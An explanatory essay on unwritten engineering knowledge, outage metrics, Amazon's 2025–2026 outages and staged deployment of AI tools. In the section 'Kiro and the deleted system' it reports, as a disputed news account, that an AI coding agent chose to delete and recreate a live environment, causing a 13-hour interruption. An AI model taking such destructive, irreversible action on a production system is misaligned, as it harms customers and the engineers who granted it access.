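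During an outage, engineers care more about restoring the service than about understanding the failure. In *Dear researchers*, Hochstein (2026), a reliability engineer and former software engineering researcher, explains that engineers will undo a recent change just because the trouble started at about the same time, and look for firmer evidence later.

The incident channel works somewhat like the railroad party line. Colleagues can read along without being called in, and some join because they recognize the problem.

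### A slow server and a keylogger

In March 2017, engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX met researchers from Ohio State University to compare failures the engineers had caught before they became outages. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes three of these failures.

In one case, a normally reliable group of servers was extremely slow to start. Even listing the files in a folder took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual on the main server or the others, and the network seemed fine. They switched to a backup server, which worked at first and then slowed down too, so they began preparing for a major outage.

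The trouble came from Logstash, a separate program that received log messages from the main server. It had begun to process them only occasionally, and they backed up until the server's own logging stalled. Normally this would have done little harm, but the company had also installed a keylogger called snoopy, which recorded every command the engineers typed, both for compliance audits and for postmortem timelines. Each command hung until snoopy's attempt to write it to the stalled log timed out. Every command the engineers typed to investigate the problem also added to the backlog. Once they shut down Logstash, the system finished starting.

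No dashboard displayed this chain of causes. The engineers apparently didn't know about it in advance either, since they considered a problem downstream of the server only late in the response. According to SNAFUcatchers, each engineer has a different, incomplete and partly outdated mental picture of the system. But the engineers were skilled at correcting these pictures together. Records of their commands and chats from the three cases show that they quickly formed explanations, tested them and dropped the ones that failed. They also knew what their colleagues were good at, so they could often divide up the work with a few terse messages.

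The postmortems continued this process. The organizers presented a rough timeline, and the people involved filled in what they had been thinking at each point. They were often surprised that the system worked that way. One participant said of the group that "our skill is in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately".

Much of the missing information was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Anyone who knew that snoopy depended on the log could have written that in a sentence, but nobody had a reason to until it mattered. Knowing which colleague to ask or which reading to distrust is harder to put in a runbook.

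### Why average recovery time misleads

Managers often judge this work by mean time to recovery (MTTR), the total duration of all incidents divided by their number. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, part of the software company's public handbook, sets a target of under 30 minutes. Steve McGhee said on a Google podcast in 2026 that people still make decisions based on MTTR "even though it doesn't make any sense".

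The main problem is that a few very long incidents dominate the average. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) gives the example of a month with nine ten-minute incidents and one that lasts six hours:

MTTR = (9 × 10 + 360) / 10 = 45 minutes

Suppose the company then buys a tool that shortens every incident by 10%. The next month again has nine minor incidents, which now take nine minutes each. It also has a major one that would have lasted eight hours without the tool and instead lasts 7.2 hours, or 432 minutes:

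MTTR = (9 × 9 + 432) / 10 = 51.3 minutes

The average has risen by 14% even though the tool helped every time. If the company had bought nothing and had a month without a major incident, its average would have fallen to 10 minutes.

In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Štěpán Davidovič of Google tested how often average incident duration fails to show a real improvement. He took real incident durations from three companies, which had between 103 and 609 incidents each in 2019. He split each company's incidents into two random groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the averages. He repeated this many times, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. According to Nash's *Rethinking Reliability* (2022), the shortened group had the longer average about a third of the time.

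A rough calculation shows why. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, modeled one of the three companies with a distribution in which half of all incidents last less than 70 minutes and 5% last more than nine hours. This implies a mean of about 153 minutes and a standard deviation of about 297, so a 10% improvement takes 15 minutes off the mean. With n incidents in each group, the difference between the two averages typically varies by chance by:

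297 × √(2/n) minutes

With 50 incidents in each group, that is about 59 minutes, four times the improvement, and the average would get worse about 40% of the time. With 300 in each group, it would still get worse about a quarter of the time.

Benninghoff thinks it would be a mistake to stop measuring durations altogether. He used the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to very long incidents than the ordinary average. With 100 incidents before a change and 100 after, each about a year's worth, he could detect a 10% improvement only 9% of the time, and he needed 4,000 on each side to detect it reliably. But he could detect a 50% improvement 97% of the time with the smaller samples. Duration data can therefore reveal a large change at one company, though not the modest ones that most new tools and procedures would produce.

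MTTR is also easy to manipulate, as Goodhart's law predicts. Google advises teams to declare incidents "early and often", which is sensible because it brings in help sooner. But if a team following this advice recorded ten more ten-minute incidents in Great Circle's month, its MTTR would fall from 45 minutes to 27.5 without any incident ending sooner. GitLab also tracks the share of its most serious incidents that engineers bring under control within 30 minutes. One very long outage distorts that share less than it distorts MTTR, but engineers still have the same reason to declare a problem under control too early.

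### Public incident reports

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which Courtney Nash started in 2021, collects what companies publish about their software failures, from social media posts to full postmortems. By late 2022 it held nearly 10,000 reports from about 600 organizations. Nash's team repeated Davidovič's simulation with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies and got much the same result. In a later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash said that only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a reliable measurement, and even its average was sometimes wrong.

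The team also found no meaningful correlation between an incident's duration and its severity. The video company Wistia had an incident that lasted 116 hours because engineers were updating some logs, and they weren't very worried about it. An AI system that ranked incidents by duration would have put this one near the top. But the severity ratings mostly came from companies' own status pages, so careless labeling could hide a real relationship.

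InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that 53% of the incidents in VOID's 2021 data ended within two hours, as far as outsiders could tell. Only about a quarter of the reports named a root cause, and very few described near misses. Companies may fail to notice near misses or prefer not to publicize them.

Companies choose what to publish, and SNAFUcatchers found that public accounts of outages omit many of the problems and trade-offs that engineers discuss privately. The VOID (2024) later drew on such accounts and an industry survey to conclude that automation often makes incidents worse. Its database doesn't include outages that automation prevented, so it can show how automation contributes to failures but not whether automation causes more of them than it prevents.

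### What runbooks and reviews are worth

In their 2016 book on site reliability engineering, Google's engineers claimed that working from a written runbook improves mean time to repair (MTTR) roughly threefold compared with improvising, but they gave no data. Even if the figure is right, the comparison may be unfair, because companies write runbooks for failures they already understand, which are probably easier to fix. But noise in the average would be unlikely to produce a threefold improvement over a year or more. It is reasonable to believe that runbooks help with familiar failures, though the threefold figure is closer to an experienced team's estimate than to a measurement.

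A near miss at GitLab in 2019 shows what can happen when people don't write things down. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) quotes the company's account. An engineer noticed that a database server in a test environment could not reconnect to Consul, a program that helps services find each other, because the security certificates had expired. The certificates dated from a trial a year earlier, and nobody had meant to use them in the live service. The team asked everyone and learned that it had lost the key for issuing new ones. GitLab.com was still running only because existing connections stayed open, and any interruption would have made its services reject new connections. Every solution the engineers considered involved restarting everything at once, but they averted the outage.

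Organizations also lose knowledge when people leave. Engineers at the software company Honeycomb told Nash that their expert on Kafka, a system for storing and transmitting data streams, had left, and for a while one colleague covered the work alone. The company then moved to a new storage arrangement, which cut the data it could replay after a failure from about 20 hours' worth to a few, and a series of incidents followed. Fred Hebert, one of the engineers, said that during such a handover "sometimes pieces fall on the ground". The departure may not have caused the incidents, since the new storage arrangement could have led to trouble even with the expert still there. If it did, the company lost the knowledge through turnover rather than by recording it.

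SNAFUcatchers warn that checklists and decision trees that look clear in the office may mislead people during a real failure. In another of their cases, an automatic update installed a broken version of Apache, the program that serves web pages, on hundreds of machines. The site stayed up because the update process was broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version. A compliance check would have flagged those servers, and fixing them would have taken the site down.

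Workshop participants unanimously considered postmortems essential, but few engineers read old ones, and one person called the library of past incidents a "write-only memory". Postmortem meetings concentrated on technical details and rarely covered staffing or pressure to release software quickly. After an expensive failure, a company might stage the discussion and avoid certain topics. An AI system that learned from such documents would learn much more about software faults than about the organization that produced them.

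### AI agents that diagnose outages

An AI incident responder starts from the same alert as the engineer on call. It groups related alerts, searches the logs and recent software changes, and looks for similar incidents in the company's records. It then suggests a cause and a remedy. Some responders can also carry out the steps in a runbook without human approval.

PagerDuty (2026), which sells such agents, says that its customer ResultsCX used automated diagnostics to cut resolution time from 40 minutes to 2. A 95% drop is too large to dismiss as normal variation in recovery times, if both periods had enough similar incidents. But PagerDuty chose this example from among its customers, and the agent may mostly handle simple, repetitive problems that a script could have fixed.

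Hochstein is less enthusiastic. In June 2026, he called the tools "hit-and-miss" because they sometimes find the cause and are sometimes far off, and an engineer can't easily tell which from the output. The AI's diagnosis is therefore one more uncertain signal to check during an outage. He thought it was still unclear how well the tools work in practice and when they fail, and he did not expect vendors or companies' trial projects to provide the answer. His judgment rests on experience rather than a controlled test, but he has no product to sell.

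Benchmarks could settle only part of this question. A typical test plants a fault in a system and scores the agent on finding it, so it covers only faults that someone already understands. All three failures discussed at the 2017 workshop came from interactions that nobody had anticipated.

Hochstein's examples suggest what an agent might not know. Companies often give their own employees new features early, so a fault that an employee reports may not affect any customers. A graph of processor use may look normal because it averages many machines, which hides one that is overloaded. Engineers who built the system may know these things without having put them in a runbook. An agent that doesn't know them can misjudge the outage even if it reasons correctly from the data.

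An outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026 confused even people who knew the system. A new internal service was sending requests of 15,000 to 20,000 items each, and every item opened its own network connection. The servers ran out of ports, the numbers a computer uses to keep connections apart. The failures produced so many error messages that writing them to disk used up memory, and the operating system shut the program down. Meanwhile, an engineer saw signs of a network problem at an outside provider and mistakenly reported on the public status page that this had caused the outage. The team restored the site by having each connection pick a random local address, which made many more combinations of address and port available. Jim Calabro, the engineer who wrote the company's account, called this fix "insane" and removed it once the team had found the cause.

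An AI agent might have done better in some respects. It can read far more log lines than a tired engineer, and it could check every program that exchanges data with a slow server, including one like Logstash that people overlook. But an agent that depends on the systems it is diagnosing can lose access to information during an outage. In the Logstash case, an agent typing commands on the server would also have had to wait for snoopy, and the log it needed to read had stalled. The Apache failure also disabled some of the monitoring tools.

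Programming offers firmer evidence about missing context. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* cites a 2025 randomized trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced developers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI tools. They said the AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about the code, such as the need to remain compatible with older versions. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. But the developers believed AI had made them faster, which suggests that engineers' own estimates of how much an AI responder helps may be unreliable.

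### Getting engineers' knowledge into the record

If missing context is the problem, companies can try to supply it by studying real failures, as the SNAFUcatchers researchers do. They use the commands and chat messages from a failure to reconstruct what each person saw and tried, and then ask about the choices. At the workshop, engineers from other companies joined in the questioning and could quickly get to the difficult details. Asking engineers to write down everything they know is unlikely to work well, because experts are usually better at solving problems than at explaining how they do it.

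Some companies now employ incident analysts to do similar work. Nash told InfoQ that the job takes some of a journalist's skills, since analysts interview the people who responded and combine their answers with chat logs and system data. The resulting account can include an engineer's reason for ignoring an alarm, which an agent could use the next time that alarm goes off.

Companies developed these methods to help people learn, and neither SNAFUcatchers nor Nash tested whether the accounts improve an AI's diagnoses. A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same agent the same past outages to diagnose twice, once with the analysts' notes on earlier incidents and once without.

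Even good notes would have gaps. In all the workshop's cases, engineers talked face to face as well as in chat, and companies did not routinely record what they said in person. Notes also go out of date, especially at a company like the one in the SNAFUcatchers report that changed its site up to 20 times a day. Engineers may also leave out their mistakes if they expect the record to count against them, a danger Li and Zhao described.

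### Has recording made any service less reliable?

None of these studies shows that instrumentation has erased the tacit knowledge that kept software operations safe. SNAFUcatchers examined a few failures closely, Davidovič tested a statistic, and VOID collected published reports. None compared the reliability of similar services with more and less recording, or with and without AI responders. Whether lost experience contributed to Amazon's recent outages is a separate dispute.

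Logging contributed to two of the failures by putting load on the machines. Snoopy slowed the engineers' commands, and writing error messages helped bring down Bluesky's servers. The engineers still had their skills in both cases. But Calabro credited detailed metrics with helping to find the cause at Bluesky, and chat logs helped the workshop's engineers reconstruct what had happened.

Deskilling is a more plausible long-term risk, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. At the companies in the workshop, less experienced engineers dealt with routine alerts, such as a disk filling up, and called in experts for the hard problems. SNAFUcatchers cite research suggesting that experts need regular contact with a system to be useful quickly when it fails. If an AI agent takes over the routine alerts, both groups could get less practice.

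Testing this would require many companies. By Benninghoff's estimate, comparing 40 companies that have AI responders with 40 that don't, each with about 100 incidents a year, could detect a 10% difference in typical incident duration within a year. The test would really need more companies, because incidents at the same company tend to resemble each other. Researchers would also need to count each company's outages and the customers affected, and then see how well the engineers coped with the AI switched off.

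## Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026 and the dispute over lost experience

In October 2025, part of Amazon's cloud failed for more than 14 hours. Some commentators blamed the departure of experienced engineers, much as Honeycomb's staff had linked their own troubles to the loss of their Kafka expert. When Amazon's online store failed several times in early March 2026, news reports blamed AI coding tools. Amazon disputes both explanations.

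### How two programs emptied an address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many of its services rely on a database called DynamoDB, which programs find through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and AWS updates them automatically as machines join or fail.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this automation broke. A program called the Planner regularly draws up plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. On the night of October 19, two Enactors came into conflict:

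1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor deleted plans much older than its own, as it was designed to do. One of them was the old plan that had just come into use.

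This left DynamoDB's main record for the region empty, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | Programs can no longer find DynamoDB |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the problem to its DNS records |
| 2:25 a.m. | They finish restoring the records, but customers can't start new servers |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers begin restarting the system that manages the servers |
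| 5:28 a.m. | New servers start again, many without working network connections |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy machines |
| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ends |

The database was back within three hours, and engineers spent most of the remaining time dealing with the consequences. Each of Amazon's physical servers must keep renewing a temporary registration, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. When the database returned, so many servers needed to register again that their attempts expired before the management system could finish them, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

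Automated monitoring then made the outage worse. New servers went into service before their network connections were ready, so they failed health checks although nothing was wrong with them. The software repeatedly removed them and put them back when they passed. A failed check normally indicates a broken machine, but in these unusual conditions it no longer did, which is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The engineers restored the lost capacity by overriding the software.

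The outage disrupted hundreds of companies, including Apple, McDonald's and Epic Games, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025). Some analysts called it Amazon's worst since 2021.

### Did missing experts slow the diagnosis?

Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, argued in The Register that the outage showed a lack of institutional knowledge. The A.V. Club's *AWS outage puts a spotlight on Amazon's AI-related layoffs* summarizes his argument that many senior engineers had left and those who remained did not know the intricacies of keeping the systems running. He cited layoffs, high attrition and anger over Amazon's return-to-office policy. Futurism's *Head in the Cloud* also reported his criticism that AWS lacked veterans.

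Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts more than 27,000 Amazon job cuts in 2022 and 2023, about 14,000 in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Amazon announced the October cuts on October 28, after the outage, and they fell mostly on middle managers. The totals don't show how many people who understood DynamoDB or the server management system had left.

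The timeline only weakly supports the claim that the diagnosis was slow. Engineers took 50 minutes to find the source, about 6% of the whole outage. That delay may have lengthened the outage by more than 50 minutes, because server registrations kept expiring until DynamoDB came back, and a faster repair might have left a smaller queue. Still, 50 minutes is quick compared with the diagnosis of an AWS outage from before the layoffs.

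In November 2020, AWS's data-streaming service, Kinesis, failed after AWS added servers to it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), the first alarms came at 5:15 a.m. Engineers had narrowed the cause to a couple of candidates by 7:51, but their leading candidate was wrong, and they did not confirm the cause until 9:39, nearly four and a half hours after the alarms. The service took about 17 hours to recover fully. Staff were also slow to post public updates because they had to use a backup tool they rarely practiced with, so unfamiliarity can delay a response even if no staff have left.

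In December 2021, automated scaling caused a surge of connections that congested Amazon's internal network. AWS (2021) reported that the congestion cut engineers off from their live monitoring data. They worked from logs instead and spent nearly two hours dealing with DNS errors, which helped some services but did not end the congestion. The engineers still had their experience, but losing the monitoring data slowed them down.

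These comparisons are limited because the 2020 failure produced a confusing variety of errors, and the 50 minutes in 2025 is only the time engineers took to locate the fault, not to explain the conflict between the Enactors. But the comparisons show that even before the cuts began, AWS could take hours to diagnose a failure.

Major outages have not become more frequent either. AWS publishes a list of reports on its largest failures. As of July 2026, the list had 15 entries for 2011 to 2021 and three for the years since, a fall from about 1.4 a year to 0.7. The numbers are small, AWS decides which failures qualify, and the list would not show a rise in smaller failures.

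Quinn's argument is more plausible for the period after 2:25 a.m., when engineers spent almost two hours trying to unjam the server management system without a written procedure. Someone who had seen a similar jam might have restarted the system sooner, but perhaps nobody at Amazon had ever seen one. If a departed engineer knew what to do, the company lost that knowledge by failing to write it down. AWS is now building tests of this recovery.

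Establishing the claim would require Amazon to disclose who had left the teams involved and what the remaining engineers tried. Investigators could then give former engineers the same information in a simulation and see whether they found the remedy faster. A broader test could use Amazon's incident reviews, known as Correction of Error, which go back more than two decades, to compare teams that lost many senior engineers with teams that kept theirs, before and after the departures. Because incident durations vary so much, the comparison would need hundreds of incidents, which a company of Amazon's size should have.

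### Kiro and the deleted system

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages at AWS. Four people told the newspaper that in mid-December engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". GeekWire sets out both sides of the dispute that followed the report.

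Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access permissions, and that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that this incident had happened in a part of the company outside AWS.

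The two accounts of the Cost Explorer incident are compatible, since Kiro could have chosen to delete the system and been able to do so because its permissions were wrong. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could also have deleted the system. But most experienced engineers would hesitate to delete a live system to fix it, and a company may have granted broad permissions for years because it could count on that hesitation. If so, the safety of those permissions depended on tacit knowledge that the agent did not share. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

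### The store failures of March 2026

In early March, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". The outage was one of four serious incidents in one week.

The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a meeting about the reliability of Amazon's store. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected many systems, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

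Roytburg reports that the newspaper later saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the second. Whoever deleted it may have done so because it was wrong, or just because it was embarrassing.

In a second rebuttal, published on March 11, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI and said that the incidents had not involved AWS. Quinn (2026) mocked both rebuttals in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, but Amazon's account is specific, and no public evidence contradicts its statement about AI-written code.

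The wiki incident is relevant to tacit knowledge even if Amazon's account is complete. Engineers who work on a system for years learn which pages of its documentation are outdated. This is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, since anyone could add a warning to the page, but people often don't bother when everyone around them knows. An engineer who opens an old page may also notice its date or a reference to a retired system, which the AI tool's answer may leave out. Nobody has shown that the people who could have warned this engineer had left Amazon, so the incident is better evidence of the danger of giving AI old records than of lost experience.

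The dispute also produced a misleading record. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes outages at both the store and AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code. The entry is dated March 10, the day before Amazon denied the claim. Anyone who uses such a database to count AI failures would be treating a disputed claim as established.

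### Two reviewers per change

Amazon's reported response went beyond AI. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. Amazon has denied having special approval rules for AI users, which is consistent with the reset if the two reviews applied to every change, whether written with or without AI.

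It is less clear that Amazon was putting its most experienced people back in charge of checking. Amazon specifically denies the requirement for senior approval, and two reviewers need not be senior.

A second review should catch more mistakes, but only if reviewers have time to do it properly. Suppose one reviewer catches half of all dangerous changes. Two working independently would catch 1 − 0.5² = 75%. But if AI tools also double the number of changes, the company needs four times as many reviews as before. If the extra work lowers each reviewer's chance to 30%, the pair would catch 1 − 0.7² = 51%, barely more than one reviewer caught before. It is not publicly known whether the reset reduced outages.

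Amazon also had measures that encouraged engineers to use AI and change more code. In a memo to Amazon's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) wrote that teams had sometimes tracked AI usage and the number of code changes because long-term results are slow to appear and hard to measure. Terkowitz called these measures "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could do harm, for instance by making software more complex. Terkowitz also wrote that they had so far correlated well with the results that matter. That may be true, but Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that the correlation will last.

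### Staff cuts, automation and AI as separate causes

The October 2025 outage has the clearest cause, a fault in ordinary automation software. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that AI played a part. Experienced engineers might have spotted the flaw earlier, but it depended on an unlikely sequence of delays, and AWS had similar problems with hidden flaws in 2020 and 2021.

The public evidence that AI-written code caused the outages is weak. The briefing note linked a pattern of incidents to AI-assisted changes, a broader category that can include code or settings a person changed on an AI tool's advice. Amazon accepts that this happened once. If the newspaper's sources are right, the Kiro incident involved an agent's action on a live system.

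The evidence about staff cuts comes mainly from Amazon engineers who told the Financial Times that their units had to handle more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts. Amazon disputes that job cuts caused an increase in outages. The engineers could be right about their own workload even if the company's total number of incidents didn't rise. For example, if two teams of ten become one team of twelve, the new team has to handle both teams' incidents. An overworked team may also respond slowly without having lost any knowledge.

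On the first of the three questions for testing each case, Treadwell wrote in an email that the store's availability "has not been good recently", which suggests that its reliability got worse, though nobody outside Amazon can tell by how much without figures for earlier years. The list of major AWS failures shows no increase. On the second question, Amazon probably lost some knowledge when so many people left, but Quinn's critique doesn't identify any specific lost knowledge that the engineers needed on October 20. The third question, whether the loss caused the harm, therefore has no answer yet.

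Even if Quinn is right, the knowledge was lost because people left, not because Amazon recorded their work. The loss would be linked to AI if Amazon had dismissed experts because it believed software could replace them. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that AI would allow the company to employ fewer people, Roytburg reports, but he later attributed the October cuts to culture. Neither statement shows that Amazon thought its logs and wikis contained what its senior engineers knew.

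## How to deploy AI where safety depends on unrecorded judgment

An AI tool gave an Amazon engineer bad advice based on an outdated wiki page. A colleague who knew the system might have warned the engineer about the page. An organization can look for such unwritten knowledge before it deploys AI. Evidence from hospitals, railways and software companies suggests nine steps for finding and protecting it, but nobody has tested them together and some have much better support than others.

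Suppose a railroad wants to install cameras in a freight yard and use AI to look for the hazards that inspectors now find on foot. Each step will take resources and can turn into a formality, so the railroad also needs to know how to recognize failure.

### Study how people do the work

The yard's procedures won't list everything its inspectors do. Cognitive task analysis is an established method for finding out what people have to notice, know and decide in a job. According to Roth and colleagues, on railroads it has typically combined observation, for instance from a locomotive cab, with structured interviews in focus groups. They began their own study of dispatchers by observing eight dispatchers over two shifts.

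Observing before interviewing makes sense because an interviewer who has watched an inspector stop at a particular switch can ask why. Researchers also learned of railroad workers' "courtesies" mainly by watching.

This takes skilled observers and some of the inspectors' time, but it should cost much less than the cameras. Two shifts are unlikely to include a rare emergency or a hard winter, so the interviews also have to cover past incidents. If the finished description of the job matches the procedure manual, the observers probably left too early or the inspectors did not trust them.

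The railroad should repeat the exercise after installing the cameras. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Inform Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2013) warns that new technology often changes people's roles, the errors they make and which situations count as routine. It recommends using cognitive task analysis from the first discussion of requirements through field tests.

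### List the informal functions to keep

The railroad should use the observers' notes to list what the inspectors do besides finding hazards. An inspector on foot may warn a crew about an approaching train or show a new worker how to set a stiff switch. Roth and colleagues describe four ways that technology can affect such teamwork: it can improve the teamwork, remove a source of information, move work from one person to another, or create a need for new communication. The railroad can ask which of these effects the cameras would have on each item in the list.

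The railroad needs to keep the function, but not necessarily the old way of performing it. In the dispatching experiment, broadcast messages warned more trains of hazards than the radio did. But the railroad may have to pay for help it used to get free, such as the warnings from passing inspectors. The list is failing if any item has no person or system responsible for it.

Scoring each role with a formula would be quicker. *When Not to Automate*, from an AI lab at the bank Santander, proposes five tests. Automation must cut costs by at least 15%, and the role must score below 0.70 on each of four risks. One of these is the tacit knowledge score, and the others cover resilience, regulation and social capital (mainly trust). A role that passes all five tests must also have a weighted average below 0.60:

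Overall risk = 0.30 × tacit knowledge + 0.25 × resilience + 0.30 × regulation + 0.15 × social capital

The lab's staff chose these weights by consensus for use in financial services. They are still checking the method against past automation decisions and have no results yet. Giving regulation as much weight as tacit knowledge may suit a bank, but there is no evidence that it suits a freight yard.

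The formula also lets a role pass the tacit knowledge test even when nobody could write down any of the role's knowledge, unless its scores for irreversibility and criticality average at least 0.5. In the lab's own example, the job of sorting and prioritizing software failures scores only 0.08 for tacit knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with what SNAFUcatchers found about engineers' unwritten expertise. The formula lowers a role's resilience risk by about 0.17 if the people in it already catch new kinds of threats, although losing those people should make automation riskier.

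The proposal is useful as a list of questions, such as whether anyone could still do the job by hand and how long the organization could manage without it, but it is not a sound basis for deciding whom to replace.

### Run the AI alongside people before removing anyone

Inspectors and the AI could search the same yard for a month without seeing each other's results, and someone could check that each reported hazard is real. Suppose the inspectors find 80 hazards and the AI finds 50, including 20 that the inspectors also found. Together they have found 80 + 50 − 20 = 110 hazards.

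A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and seeing how many in a second catch have marks. Here, the AI found 20 of the 80 hazards that people found, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all hazards, its 50 must be a quarter of the total:

Estimated total = 80 × 50 / 20 = 200

That would leave about 90 that neither people nor the AI found. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the overlap is only 20, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 140 to 250.

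The main assumption is that a hazard people have found is no more or less likely than any other to be one the AI finds. That fails if people and the AI are good at different things. Suppose the yard has two kinds of hazard, loose bolts, which people notice more easily, and shifted rails, which the AI detects more easily:

| | Found by people | Found by AI | Found by both | Estimated total | Missed by both |
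|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose bolts | 60 | 15 | 10 | 90 | 25 |
| Shifted rails | 20 | 35 | 10 | 70 | 25 |
| Sum of the two kinds | 80 | 50 | 20 | 160 | 50 |
| One estimate for all hazards | 80 | 50 | 20 | 200 | 90 |

The last two rows use the same finds, but separating the two kinds of hazard lowers the estimate of missed hazards from 90 to 50. Combining them makes the overlap look low, which wrongly raises the estimate.

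The estimate can also be too low. An AI that learned from inspectors' past reports will tend to find the same hazards they do, and the high overlap lowers the estimate. The estimate also omits hazards that neither can detect, such as a crack inside a rail.

The 60 hazards that only people found are a more reliable figure, because the railroad would have missed them without its inspectors, compared with 30 it would have missed without the AI. Asking the inspectors how they noticed those 60 may also add to the list of functions to keep.

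During the trial, the railroad has to pay for both kinds of inspection and for someone to check the results. The comparison is no longer valid if inspectors look at the AI's findings before they go out, or if managers cut inspectors' hours before the trial ends.

### Reduce the checking in stages

Utah is testing a version of this approach in which doctors check the AI's work instead of doing the same work separately. In a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, an app from Nolla Health issues adults' first prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

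ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the three stages as the company explained them:

1. Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterward. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

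ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives slightly different timing, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To advance a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It is also unclear whether the app needs federal approval, because a state can waive only its own laws, as the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology.

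It is sensible to start with a mild condition and a short list of treatments, and to set the criteria beforehand. But the agreement target is not very demanding, since Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. Agreement may also overstate the AI's accuracy, because a doctor who sees a reasonable suggestion may accept it without considering alternatives. For some patients, doctors could choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

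The final stage could easily miss uncommon errors. If 1 in 200 of the app's prescriptions is wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of containing no wrong ones. Reviewing side effects helps only when patients report them. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, but a drug that can kill would need a larger sample.

### Measure harm as well as compliance

A US rule for truck drivers shows what can happen when monitoring improves compliance. Since December 2017, nearly all large trucks have had to carry electronic logging devices, which record drivers' working hours and are harder to falsify than paper logbooks. The government expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

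Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using four million roadside inspections and federal crash records from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared smaller companies with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier.

The drivers did comply better with the hours limits. Researchers reported in EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) that the worst violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule took effect, and by more than half under strict enforcement. Among companies with a single truck, hours violations fell by 43%, but unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that crashes rose by 11.6% for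 independent owner-operators and by 9% for companies with 2 to 20 trucks.

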